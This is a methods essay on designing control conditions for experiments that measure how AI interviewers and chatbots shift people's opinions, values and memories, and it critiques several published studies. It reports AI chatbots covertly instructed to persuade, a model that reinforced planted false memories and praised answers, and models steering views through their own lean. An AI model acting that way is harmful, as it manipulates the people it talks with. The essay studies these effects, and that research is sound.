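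Subtracting the control group's drift leaves a shift of 0.32 points for the non-directive conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* reports 0.37 points (interval 0.09 to 0.66), or about 0.14 standard deviations. Its estimate is higher because it applies to a person who starts at the midpoint of the scale, while the participants started slightly on the "not far enough" side. The effect is small, but it comes from a single conversation with a model that had no instructions to favour either side.

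Everyone took the pretest, so nobody can check whether it changed how people responded to the model. The researchers tried to limit that risk by asking only one pretest question about feminism and placing it among questions on social media and climate change. The pretest made the comparison between groups more precise, because opinions had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points across people, while individual changes had standard deviations of only 0.9 points in the control group and 1.5 in the non-directive group. Using the final answers alone, the difference between those two groups is 0.30 points toward "not far enough", with an interval from about 0.9 in that direction to 0.3 in the other. An experiment with the same number of participants and no pretest would therefore not have detected an effect.

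Unequal dropout is another possible source of error. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 were missing from the final analysis, many because they never opened the voice application or could not start a conversation. Control participants did not need to have a conversation with a model. A test for a difference in dropout rates between the groups gave p = 0.064, which the researchers read as no evidence of a difference, but it is not strong evidence of equal rates either. The remaining groups had similar opinions at the start, which makes a large distortion less likely.

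### A control condition about cats and dogs

An unrelated conversation gives the control group the experience of talking to an AI, which a recorder does not. DeliberationBench, a study of how models influence opinions, had its control group talk to a model about travel, and Teng and colleagues used everyday topics such as whether people prefer cats or dogs.

In Teng and colleagues' experiment, 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the person's judgement. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. For the other four, the chatbot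 kept to an everyday topic. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

Each participant was therefore their own control, which removes stable differences between strict and lenient people. The two kinds of conversation lasted equally long and used the same underlying model, and every reply ended with an open question. Participants also found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. A difference in the ratings is thus unlikely to come from spending five minutes with a friendly AI or from having a better impression of one chatbot.

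Because the same people also took part in the control condition, one conversation could affect the next. The order was random, so someone might hear the chatbot excuse a player who passes the ball only to his close friends, then chat about dogs and judge a rude student. If the argument for leniency carried over, the control ratings fell too, and the comparison understated the chatbot's influence.

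For the 47 people who returned, the average ratings were as follows.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for which the chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Acts followed by an unrelated conversation | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Difference between the two changes | | −0.47 | −0.47 |

Over the two weeks, ratings of the discussed acts kept falling, but so did ratings of the control acts, and the difference between the two changes stayed the same. Teng and colleagues nevertheless report that the chatbot's effect grew stronger. For the stricter direction, which only 26 people could contribute to, the difference grew from 1.25 to 1.52 points, but the further rise in those people's ratings after the first session was well within chance.

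The comparison is vulnerable to regression to the mean, which more participants would not fix. A rating reflects both a settled view and the mood of the moment. Acts that someone first rated high include some that seemed worse than usual at that moment, so their ratings tend to fall the second time whatever happens in between. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot argued for leniency only when the first rating was high and for strictness only when it was low, so it pushed in the direction the ratings would have tended to drift anyway. The control acts included both high and low first ratings, whose drifts toward the middle largely cancel in the average. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean as the explanation. A direct check would compare only acts with similar first ratings, such as acts from the leniency conversations and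 control acts that the same people had first rated above 5.

### "No change" in a small control group

Teng and colleagues write that the control condition "produced no changes", but the statistical test supports only the weaker claim that no significant change was detected. With so few people, a real drift could go undetected.

They also expressed each person's change as a percentage of the starting rating. Two weeks later, ratings in the control condition had changed by an average of 3%, with a standard deviation between people of about 30 percentage points. For the 45 people in that comparison, their published figures give a rough 95% interval of −6% to 12%. (The average percentage change was positive although the average rating fell, because a point is a larger percentage of a low rating than of a high one.) The chatbot that tried to persuade people had moved them by 8.7% immediately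 after the conversation, which is within that interval. If the control ratings had truly drifted by that much over two weeks, a study of this size would have failed to detect it about half the time.

The interval for the control condition is much narrower immediately after the conversation, from about −5% to 1%, so any drift within the session was small. People may have given similar ratings because they remembered their answers from a few minutes earlier and repeated them. After two weeks they are less likely to remember, and the ratings varied more. A control group's stability right after a conversation is therefore weak evidence that it would also be stable two weeks later.

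Researchers who want to claim that a control group's ratings did not change need an equivalence test. They choose a margin before the study, such as 5% of the starting rating, and claim stability only if the results rule out a larger change. In Teng and colleagues' follow-up, the interval is too wide to support that claim. The estimate of the chatbot's effect does not depend on showing stability, however, because subtracting the control group's average removes any drift that both conditions share, whether or not that drift is significant.

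### Choosing an unrelated subject

An unrelated conversation works as a control only if its topic doesn't affect the values being measured. Pets and travel are probably safe topics when a study measures opinions about feminism. Value questionnaires cover a much wider range of concerns, and few pleasant topics are unrelated to all of them. Talking about a trip to Peru might make people think of stimulation, one of Schwartz's ten values, and talking about an elderly dog might make them think of benevolence, another of the ten. If scores are adjusted to show relative priority, a rise in stimulation could also lower the score for the value the study is about.

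A researcher can test the choice of unrelated topic by adding a no-dialogue baseline. If people who chat about travel give the same average answers as people who have no conversation, within a margin fixed in advance, the topic is suitable and contact with an AI has little effect by itself. If the averages differ, either the topic or the contact could be the cause, and a second unrelated topic would help to tell them apart. A difference that appears with travel but not with cooking probably comes from the topic.

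### The conversation or the model?

Random assignment in *The AI's Poker Face* supports the claim that talking with GPT-4o about feminism for ten minutes moved people further than recording their own views did. The paper also suggests that the model has its own lean on the subject, which shows even without instructions. This is plausible, since other research has found that language models lean left on political questions. But comparison with the control group cannot separate the effect of the model's lean from the effect of a longer discussion.

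The control group recorded a short statement, while the others talked for ten minutes. Someone who starts out thinking that feminism has gone too far may remember, after eight minutes, how a colleague treated his sister, even if the model is unbiased. The researchers mention that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer and that people may feel pressure to give a progressive answer, either of which could affect a conversation with anyone.

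The groups in which GPT-4o had a position to defend provide stronger evidence of steering. Relative to the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model argued for that position, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it argued for that one. The two groups had the same model, subject and time limit, so the 1.34-point gap between them must come from the assigned position and the way the model defended it.

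The researchers interpret the lopsided result, 0.96 against 0.38, as further evidence of the model's own lean, but there is another possible explanation. The same two figures would result if arguing for either side moved people 0.67 points toward that side, and every conversation about feminism also moved them 0.29 points toward "not far enough". The 0.29 could be the model's lean, but it could equally be the effect of talking about feminism for ten minutes with anyone. It is also close to the 0.37 that the model produced without a position to defend.

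GPT-4o probably did some steering in the non-directive conversations. In 73% of them, it brought in facts or examples that the person had not mentioned, according to another model that coded the transcripts. Those additions could have changed people's answers, but the coding cannot show by how much, or whether a different questioner would have brought up the same things.

Teng and colleagues' unrelated conversations leave a similar gap. Their chatbot had instructions to persuade, so its arguments probably had some effect. But people in the control condition spent five minutes thinking about pets, while people in the other condition spent them thinking about the act they were going to judge again. That reflection alone might soften a harsh first judgement of a manager who promoted a relative. To find out, researchers would need a group that spends the same five minutes thinking about the manager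 without a chatbot responding, for instance by answering written questions about why he might have done it.

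## What does a scripted questionnaire control for, and what does it leave in?

A scripted questionnaire about the manager would have made Teng and colleagues' control participants think about him instead of about pets. If such a script matches the interview closely, the remaining difference between the interview and control groups is the effect of the model's choice of questions and its replies.

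### What the script has to match

A script should cover the topics the model usually raises. Researchers can run pilot interviews, list the topics that come up in most of them and write a fixed question for each. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) did something similar in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, asking ten broad questions and then three to five follow-ups tailored to each person's answers. For 26 of them, the researchers added four fixed follow-ups about the kinds of material that tailored follow-ups usually pursue, such as a compromise the person had been forced to make.

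The number of questions should match too, but the amount of writing can still differ. In that study, the fixed follow-ups and their answers came to a median of 368 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 532 for the adaptive ones. Part of the gap may come from the adaptive questions themselves, which quoted the person's earlier answers. Su and colleagues tested how well another model could use each transcript to predict people's choices in 25 dilemmas, and the adaptive follow-ups gave no detectable advantage (40.2% correct against 39.4%). The study can't show whether the interview steered those choices, because everyone was interviewed before facing the dilemmas.

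The interface is easier to copy. *Can AI interview?* (2026), which compares AI interviewers with human ones, used the same chat window for both, with a typing animation and a send button that stayed inactive until the next question appeared. A script can run in the same window at the same pace. But the researchers told participants at the start who would interview them, and acknowledge that this may have affected participants' behaviour. A scripted arm has the same problem if its participants know they are filling in a form. One remedy is to give all participants the same accurate description of what might happen. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) compared a scripted survey with two versions in which a model asked follow-up questions. According to the *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing Online Appendix*, the researchers used the consent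 form to tell all participants that they might receive questions from an AI chatbot.

The two arms can also share an opening. Every conversation in Rahman and colleagues' experiment began with the same message, which participants could send but not edit, so that the model would not start by agreeing with whatever view the person expressed first. The readers in that experiment had no exchange, so their results do not show what a scripted arm would have produced.

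Time and amount of writing are harder to match because they depend on the participants. A researcher could ask for at least four sentences per answer or keep each page open for two minutes. But if the model's questions influence the values people report partly by getting them to write more, requiring the same amount of writing in the script removes that part of the influence from the comparison. A researcher who wants to know whether model A does anything beyond making people write more should match the length, but a company choosing between its existing form and model A should not.

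Adjusting for word count afterwards is a poor substitute. People who write 200 words on a form are probably unusually interested in the subject, while many people write 200 words when they get repeated follow-up questions from a model. Comparing participants with equal word counts would therefore compare different kinds of people, despite random assignment.

### Checking a script for slant

No script is neutral in every respect, but researchers can look for particular kinds of slant. A simple check is to pair each question with a similarly worded one about the other side. For example, researchers could pair "What would the promotion make possible for you?" with "What would more time at home make possible for you?" and ask half the participants the career question first.

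Suppose, on the invented scale from career (1) to family (7), people average 4.04 when the career question comes first and 4.16 when the family question does. The order changes the average by 0.12, and the mean of the two averages is 4.10, the same as for the earlier script. Using both orders equally often cancels the order effect but not an effect that both versions share. Both averages are still above the no-dialogue baseline of 4.00.

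Before the study, people from opposing sides, such as career coaches and campaigners for shorter hours, could review the script and each predict which way it will move people. If both groups predict that it will move people toward family, researchers should revise it. Researchers can also mix the script's questions with questions from the model's transcripts and ask reviewers to mark the slanted ones without knowing the source of each. This tests the interviewer by the same standard as the script. If the reviewers can't agree on one script, the researchers can use several.

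Participants can also judge the questions. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), respondents rated how impartial an AI interviewer was. Such ratings pick up slant that people notice and could therefore resist. They can miss the more worrying questions, which seem fair but still change the answer.

### A fixed "why?" and an AI that asks follow-ups

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, ran an experiment at Ohio State University and the University of Houston that included a fixed open question and an AI interviewer. In December 2024, they randomly assigned 2,243 US adults to five arms of about 450 people each. The topics were whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good or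 bad for the country. The closed question on each topic had seven answer options.

Participants in the first arm answered only the closed questions. Those in the second also answered a fixed question after each one, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" Those in the third instead had a short interview with an AI about each closed question after answering it. Those in the fourth had the interview before the closed question, and those in the fifth had only the interview. Everyone then answered some questions about politics and personality, followed by the closed questions at the end of the survey.

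The table shows how much each kind of follow-up changed the results compared with the arm that had only closed questions. A positive shift toward the extremes means answers ended further from the middle of the scale than they began. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Added to the closed-only result | Fixed "why?" | AI follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed their answer on immigration | 6 percentage points (2 to 11) | 13 points (9 to 18) |
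| People who changed their answer on tariffs | 3 points (−1 to 7) | 8 points (4 to 11) |
| Shift toward the extremes, immigration | 0.057 scale points (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Shift toward the extremes, tariffs | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

The lower limit of 0.02 for the AI follow-up on tariffs is probably a misprint for 0.002, since the other intervals extend about equally far on both sides of the estimate.

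A single fixed question produced 6 of the 13 extra percentage points on immigration and 3 of the 8 on tariffs. In a study with only the closed questions and the AI follow-up, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the AI. This agrees with earlier work on web surveys, in which, according to Barari and colleagues, fixed follow-ups slightly increase how often people change earlier answers.

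The AI follow-up still led more people to change their answers than the fixed question did, by 7 percentage points on immigration and 5 on tariffs. Rough intervals calculated from the published figures are 2 to 12 points for immigration and 1 to 9 for tariffs. Expecting to talk to a chatbot can't easily explain the difference, because the researchers told both groups to expect a chatbot conversation. They didn't tell the closed-only group this, so the effect of the fixed question may include some effect of the announcement.

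But the fixed question matched the interview in little else. The researchers told the AI to ask up to three follow-ups. People in the AI arms wrote more than twice as much as people who answered the fixed question, with about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs. Judging by the published hourly pay, the whole survey took a median of about 12 minutes with the AI follow-up and 9 with the fixed one. The extra changes could therefore come from people spending about three more minutes explaining themselves.

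The topics differed as well. The prompt told the AI to find out how strongly people held their opinion and whether they were open to counter-arguments. People asked what might change their minds may think of an argument that does, which they aren't prompted to do when asked only for their reasons. A better script would have included three fixed questions, asking for the person's reasons, the strength of the opinion and what might change it. If the AI still produced more changes than that script, the likely causes would be its wording, its replies and the way it adapted its questions.

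The AI seems to have rarely judged people's opinions. Another model checking the transcripts flagged corrections in about 6% of the interviews and pushback in about 5%, and many of the flagged cases were actually requests for examples or details. The AI broke some instruction in about half of the interviews, but nearly always by asking two questions at once. Evaluative comments are therefore unlikely to explain most of the extra changes.

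### Did the AI polarise people?

The results for extremity give less support to the idea that AI interviewing has a special effect. On immigration, the fixed question produced 0.057 of the 0.064-point shift, nearly nine tenths. On tariffs, it produced 0.024 of 0.045, about half. Chance could easily explain the differences of 0.007 and 0.021 between the two kinds of follow-up. The shifts are also tiny, since a net 6 people in 100 moving one step away from the middle would produce the larger one.

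The press release *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025) attributes the polarisation to explaining one's reasoning to the AI, but omits the similar shift after the fixed question. The data fit the simpler claim that explaining an answer makes it slightly more extreme, whether the request comes from an AI or a fixed question. This claim is also uncertain, because both intervals for the fixed question include zero.

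### When the AI goes first

People interviewed before the closed question on immigration gave answers 0.35 points more favourable to legal status (interval 0.13 to 0.57), or about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers found no such shift on tariffs. The immigration shift was larger than any shift toward the extremes, and it matters more for value interviews because they usually record people's priorities at the end.

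The comparison groups were the three arms that answered the closed question first. Nobody in them had yet explained anything or spoken to an AI, so they served as a no-dialogue baseline. Before answering the same question, people in the AI-first arm read an open question, wrote down their reasons, replied to the AI and then saw an introduction telling them that they had now "thought it through". The 0.35-point difference therefore includes the effects of all these steps.

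No arm began with a fixed open question, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from the AI. If people who first explained their views on a form had also ended 0.30 points higher, the AI would have contributed very little, but if they had matched the baseline, nearly all of the shift would have come from the interview. The arm with the fixed "why?" can't be used to separate these possibilities, because its participants chose an answer before explaining it and could stick to it.

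The opening question may have contributed. The AI conversation on immigration opened by asking what people thought of the idea that undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay, which presents one side. The tariff conversation asked what they thought about increasing tariffs, without presenting an argument for or against. The two subjects differ in many other ways, so this is only a possibility. A scripted arm with the same opening question would have controlled for that question's effect.

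These figures come from a June 2025 draft. Su and colleagues cite the version that *Public Opinion Quarterly* published in 2026 as an advance article under a longer title. The numbers in that version may differ.

### A form, a scripted chatbot and a chatbot that agrees

Few experiments compare conditions that differ as little as those of Chan and colleagues. They measured false memories rather than values, but their four arms separate the effect of questions from that of replies more clearly than the Ohio State design does. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery and assigned 50 to each arm.

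Participants in the control arm went straight to the final questions about the video. Those in another arm first filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One asked about a camera in front of the store where the robbers had dropped off their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. In the scripted-chatbot arm, a supposed AI police chatbot asked the same 25 questions and did not comment on the answers. In the generative-chatbot arm, the chatbot also asked these questions, and a language model replied to each answer.

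The table gives the average number of false memories out of a possible five.

| Arm | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions beforehand | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Right after the questioning, the generative chatbot's average was 1.28 above the control arm's. Of that difference, 0.54 came from the questions on the form, 0.26 from presenting them as a conversation with an AI, and 0.48 from the replies. The questions contributed more than the replies, even though everyone got the same ones. A fixed script can steer people strongly if its questions presuppose something. A value questionnaire could have the same effect if it included a question about what a woman would regret about missing her daughter's childhood, which presupposes that she will miss it.

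Chan and colleagues instructed the model to agree with the participant's answer and reinforce it, so its replies were much more extreme than a value interviewer's would normally be. If someone said that there had been a camera where the robbers left the car, the chatbot called the answer correct, added details about what the camera had probably recorded and praised the person's attention. The experiment shows how a model's replies can affect memory, but it doesn't show how a model behaves without an instruction to agree.

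The chatbot made errors worse because the questions had already suggested them. A value interview has no false premise to reinforce, but a model that agreed with everyone might strengthen opposite priorities in different people. This would widen the spread of the answers without moving the average.

The difference of 0.26 false memories between the form and the scripted chatbot was not statistically significant (p = 0.594), but 50 people per arm is too few to show that the chat format makes no difference. A 95% interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the format could have no effect, or one larger than the estimated effect of the replies. An equivalence test with a margin of, say, 0.2 false memories would have needed far more people.

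A week later, the scripted chatbot's average was slightly below the form's, so a large effect of the format is less likely. The estimated effect of the replies is also uncertain. The paper reports a significant difference between the two chatbots (p = 0.04), but a rough interval for the difference in averages runs from about zero to 1.0. That difference was still 0.42 a week later.

Over the same week, the control arm's average nearly doubled while the generative chatbot arm's hardly changed, so the chatbot arm's lead fell from 1.28 to 0.82. Many of the extra errors in the chatbot arm may have been ones that people would have made a week later without it.

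### "Is that correct?"

A model can also summarise what someone has said and ask them to confirm it. In the earlier example, the model suggested to the woman that time with her daughter mattered most, and she agreed that it probably did. Barari and colleagues provide evidence on how readily people accept such summaries.

In July 2024, 1,800 members of a US online panel were asked about the most important national problem, the economy, their main news source and their job. Everyone used the same chat interface. One arm had no follow-ups. In another, a model assigned each answer to a category, such as "cost of living" for a remark about expensive groceries, and asked the person to confirm it. In the third, the model asked for more detail or a clearer answer. The model, SmartProbe, belongs to the GPT-3 family, so a current model might classify answers better.

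When the model suggested a category for people's answers about the most important problem, they confirmed it 96% of the time, but human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with it only 80% of the time. For news sources, the figures were 93% and 61%. The researchers attribute the gap to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes. People also know things about their own answers that a coder can't see, so some of those who said yes were probably right. But that is a weak explanation for why fewer than 5% chose "none of the above" when coders applied it to between 10% and 40% of the answers, depending on the question.

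This kind of steering may change the record without changing the person. If the model records "family" and the woman says yes out of politeness, her elicited value is family even if a later questionnaire shows that her values haven't changed. Comparison with a script without summaries measures the combined effect, provided both arms use the same final measure. To measure acquiescence directly, researchers could have the model ask a random half of the participants whether family matters most and the other half whether career does, regardless of what they had said. If 70% of the first half agreed to family and 60% of the second half agreed to career, at least 30% would have said yes to either.

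The study mostly measured the quality of the answers. When the model asked for more detail, people gave more specific answers and more reasons, and the average chat lasted six minutes instead of three. The study offers less evidence on whether follow-ups changed what people thought, partly because the question formats differed between arms. For news sources and jobs, people in the scripted arm chose from a list, while people in the other arms wrote in their own words. Only the question on the most important problem began in the same open form for everyone.

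More people also drop out of longer interviews. The arms ended up the same size because recruitment continued until each had 601 complete interviews, but 88 people (about 13%) dropped out of one of the arms with follow-ups, compared with 43 (about 7%) in the scripted arm. A script as long as the interviews with follow-ups would probably reduce that gap.

### Replaying one person's questions to another

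Even a carefully matched script contains the researchers' choice of topics and words. A study could use the model's choices instead by replaying questions from its interviews. In this yoked control, each person in the comparison arm is paired with someone in the interview arm and answers the questions the model asked that person.

1. Model A interviews the people in the live arm, and the researchers save each person's questions in order.
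2. They remove comments such as "that sounds like an important step", so that only the questions remain.
3. They randomly pair each person in the replay arm with one saved set of questions.
4. That person sees the questions one at a time in the same chat window, types an answer to each and then gets the next one, whatever the answer was.
5. Everyone fills in the same final value questionnaire.

The pairing gives both arms the same topics, wording and number of questions without a specially designed matching script, so the arms differ only in which questions go to which people. For example, if model A asked a third of the live arm about weekends, a third of the replay arm gets the same question.

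Let $q_i$ be the questions the model composes for person $i$, and let $q_j$ be the questions it composed for someone else. $Y_i(q)$ is the final answer person $i$ would give after the questions $q$. If the live model also makes no comments, the contrast between the arms is

$$E[Y_i(q_i)] - E[Y_i(q_j)]$$

Both averages cover the same collection of questions, so the model's tendency to choose certain topics cancels out. The difference between the averages shows the effect of giving each person questions that fit their own replies. Researchers measure the effect of the model's topic choices by comparing the replay arm with a scripted questionnaire.

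For example, suppose people average 4.10 after the script, 4.16 after replayed questions, 4.20 after a live interview without comments and 4.30 after model A's usual interview. The 0.20-point difference between the script and model A then splits into 0.06 for the model's choice of topics and words, 0.04 for fitting the questions to the person and 0.10 for the comments. The 0.06 would include any effect of model A raising family too often, and comparing the live interview only with the replay would subtract it out.

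Replayed questions may not make sense to the person answering them. A retired man without children could be asked what his promotion would make possible, then whether time with his daughter matters most. He may stop taking the conversation seriously and give three-word answers. His final answers then change less than they would have after a sensible questionnaire, so the comparison overstates the effect of the live interview's adaptive questions. He may also realise that the questions came from someone else's interview and infer from them what other people value.

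Researchers can reduce the mismatch by pairing people with similar first answers, so that a woman who mentions a promotion gets the questions from the interview of another person who did. They could also let a model adjust the details, changing "your daughter" to "your brother" while keeping the topic and the order. But as the questions fit the new person better, the replay arm shares more of the model's adaptation, so the measured effect of adaptation shrinks.

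Researchers can check directly whether replay confuses people by comparing it with an ordinary script on how much people write, how many drop out and how often they say a question made no sense. If people in the replay arm write half as much as people with the script, the difference between the live and replay arms reflects confusion as well as adaptation. Researchers should also avoid replaying one saved interview to many people unless their analysis accounts for the reuse, because everyone who receives the same odd question may react in the same way.

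It is easier to replay a conversation to a model than to a person. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes experiments that kept the earlier conversation fixed, rewrote one message from the human participant and recorded how the model responded. The rewrite changed the model's next move in the predicted direction across four models. Before a study, researchers could use the same method to measure how much model A's next question depends on what a person has just said. If model A asks nearly everyone about family, regardless of whether they have just mentioned work, friends or religion, replayed questions will fit most people fairly well.

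Nobody can put a person back at the same point in a conversation and change one sentence, so the replay arm has to rely on averages over different people.

### Varying the questions and the replies separately

An interviewer that adapts its questions often comments on the answers too. To separate the effects of the two, researchers can test all four combinations of fixed or adaptive questions, with or without evaluative comments. The averages below are invented and use the script and model A from the earlier examples.

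| | No comments | Evaluative comments | Effect of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 4.10 | 4.14 | 0.04 |
| Adaptive questions | 4.20 | 4.30 | 0.10 |
| Effect of adaptive questions | 0.10 | 0.16 | |

Comments shift people's answers by 0.04 points when the questions are fixed and by 0.10 when they are adaptive. A researcher who ran only the fixed-question conditions in the top row would conclude that comments barely matter. Praise may have more effect after a follow-up question has led someone to say something personal. The 0.06 difference between the two effects is an interaction, and detecting it takes a large sample, as it does in the Solomon design.

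Chan and colleagues' two chatbots correspond to the top row, since both asked fixed questions and only one commented on the answers. Austin and colleagues' two conditions, a fixed "why?" and an AI follow-up, come close to the left-hand column, because the AI rarely evaluated anyone's opinion. Neither experiment included all four combinations, and their results can't be combined because one measured false memories and the other measured changed opinions.

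*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment on trust in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of a model. The versions crossed two features of the model's replies, its conversational manner and whether it adapted its stance to the person's. To make the stance comparable, the researchers had every version ask for the person's opinion at the second step of the conversation, and two people checked 50 of the transcripts to see whether the model had understood that opinion.

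In an interview about values, one model could write the questions and another the comments. The question writer would see the person's answers but not the comments, so an instruction to praise people could affect the next question only through the answers. For example, if praise for the promotion leads the woman to write more about work, the question writer will ask more about work. The effect of the comments in the adaptive row therefore includes the effect of any questions they lead to, whereas with fixed questions only the comments change.

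An interviewer that makes no comments can still influence people through its questions. PsyPost (2026), a psychology news site, describes a persuasion experiment in which one version of a chatbot gave counter-arguments and another held a "motivational interview", asking reflective questions meant to help people convince themselves of a new view. A model can do the same without being instructed to if it asks only about the benefits of one choice. In the crossed design, that influence would appear as an effect of the adaptive questions, even in an arm where the model never expressed an opinion.

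## What does a comparison with human interviewers show?

Human interviewers can also steer people by asking only about the benefits of one choice, praising an answer or suggesting the next answer. So the 0.15-point difference between model A and the human interviewers in the earlier example didn't show how much either had steered people. The difference would have been the same if the model had moved nobody and the humans had moved people 0.15 points toward career. Ruling that out requires a third arm with no interviewer.

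*Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey* (Beullens and Loosveldt, 2016) traces the problem of interviewers influencing survey results back to 1929, when a researcher named Rice observed that interviewers interpreted the situation of homeless people through their own frameworks.

### How far human interviewers differ

If interviewers had no influence and each questioned a random sample of people, their average results would differ only by chance. Survey researchers measure any further difference with the intra-interviewer correlation, which is the share of the variance in answers that lies between interviewers:

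$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{int}}{\sigma^2_{int} + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{int}$ is the variance between interviewers, and $\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}$ is the variance among people who had the same interviewer. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) reports values from 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with medians typically below 0.02. Beullens and Loosveldt put most published values between 0.00 and 0.05, but report much higher ones for some countries in the European Social Survey.

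A 2% share of the variance is a larger effect than it sounds. Variance is in squared units, so the typical distance between one interviewer's results and the average depends on the square root of the share. The table converts the share into standard deviations and into points on the invented scale from career (1) to family (7), assuming that people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

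| Share of variance due to interviewers | Typical lean of one interviewer, in standard deviations | The same lean in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

At a share of 0.02, the typical human interviewer's lean is about as large as the shift GPT-4o produced in *The AI's Poker Face* when it discussed feminism without a position to defend.

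Some of the variance may come from whom interviewers talk to rather than what they ask or say. In face-to-face surveys, interviewers often work near where they live, so their results can differ because they visited different neighbourhoods. They may also persuade different kinds of people to take part. Randomly assigning people to interviewers solves the neighbourhood problem. Beullens and Loosveldt explain that this is too expensive across a whole country, but an online experiment can do it at almost no cost.

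Evidence that interviewers affect survey answers comes from several surveys and methods. *Bounding Interviewer Effects* (Dillon, Karlan and Udry, 2026) used repeat checks from nine large household surveys and found strong evidence of differences between interviewers, both face to face and by telephone. Questions about values may be more prone to these effects than most. *What Types of Survey Questions are Prone to Interviewer Effects?* (Stefkovics, Batiz and colleagues, 2025) compared about 29,000 intra-interviewer correlations from 28 countries, and an earlier version of that analysis found that attitude questions and other non-factual questions were especially susceptible.

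Interviewers can also change how answers relate to one another. Beullens and Loosveldt illustrate this with invented data in which one interviewer gets high answers on both calorie intake and body mass index and another gets low answers on both, which makes the two look more closely related than they are. In a study of values, an interviewer who responds warmly to stories about children might raise reported benevolence and lower reported achievement for everyone she interviews. The two values would then seem more opposed than they are in people she didn't interview.

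### A push that all interviewers share

The intra-interviewer correlation measures only differences between interviewers. If every interviewer raises people's reported devotion to family by 0.10 points, all the averages rise equally and the correlation doesn't change. The correlation can therefore be near zero even when interviewers have a large influence. Similarly, a comparison of two models can show no difference because both steer people the same way.

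Social desirability is a likely source of such a shared push. In a 2025 paper comparing AI and human interviewers, Wuttke and colleagues cite research showing that an interviewer's presence often makes people more engaged but also more likely to give answers that make a good impression. Davis, Couper and colleagues (2009), in *Interviewer effects in public health surveys*, expect interviewer effects to be strongest for racial attitudes, sensitive behaviour and other topics where some answers are more respectable than others. Career and family fit that description, because some people will hesitate to tell a stranger that they would rather be at work than with their children.

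The pressure may also depend on who the interviewer is. Olson and colleagues list interviewers' sex, race, age, attitudes and voices among the characteristics that can be associated with different answers. Interviewers' own opinions are harder to study because respondents can't see them. Stefkovics (2023) notes in *The association between the interviewers' and the respondents' political attitudes* that there is considerable evidence on interviewers' basic characteristics but little on how their beliefs shape the answers they get.

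A model has no age or family, though people may imagine both from its voice. Some respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they felt more comfortable talking to an AI interviewer than to a human, which could make them more candid about ambition.

### Standardised and conversational interviewing

Survey organisations try to limit interviewers' influence through standardised interviewing. According to Olson and colleagues, this means that interviewers read each question exactly as written, record the answer as given and follow up an inadequate answer without suggesting a better one. Critics doubt that this works for sensitive or complicated questions, and interviewers often depart from the rules when asking them. Conversational interviewing allows interviewers to explain what a question means.

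Suppose an interviewer asks the woman how important success is to her, and she asks whether bringing up a child counts. A standardised interviewer would typically reply that success is whatever it means to her. A conversational interviewer could tell her that the question is about work, which clears up the misunderstanding but also excludes raising her daughter from her answer. Wuttke and colleagues cite studies in which flexible interviewers improved the quality of the data. Improvement is easy to define for a question about the number of rooms in a house, because a better answer is closer to the true number. A question about values has no such fact to check against, so it is harder to say whether the explanation improved her answer or just changed it.

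The style of the human interviews determines what the comparison measures. If humans read out a script while model A composes its own follow-ups, the difference between the arms includes the effects of both the follow-ups and talking to a machine. For a like-for-like comparison, the human interviewers need the same topic guide as the model and as much freedom to depart from it. Standardised human interviewers are more useful as a comparison for a scripted questionnaire. If people read the questions on a screen in one arm and hear a person ask them in the other, the difference reflects both having an interviewer and hearing the questions instead of reading them.

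### Six human interviews and five AI interviews

In their 2025 experiment, Wuttke and colleagues gave human interviewers and GPT-4 the same questionnaire about politics and democracy. The participants were students in an online seminar on survey methods. After a ten-minute talk on good interviewing, the instructors randomly assigned them to roles. Some students interviewed their classmates, and GPT-4 interviewed others. The researchers collected six interviews by students and five by GPT-4.

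Two assistants then checked every turn against the guidelines. They counted an average of 72 violations per AI interview and 64 per human interview, but the kinds of violation differed. The AI accounted for 67% of the cases in which an interviewer judged an answer, usually by praising it, as when it told one person that their definition of politics was "quite insightful". The students accounted for 75% of the cases in which an interviewer suggested an answer or an association. They also neglected to restate people's answers, while the AI usually failed to follow up surprising or unclear ones.

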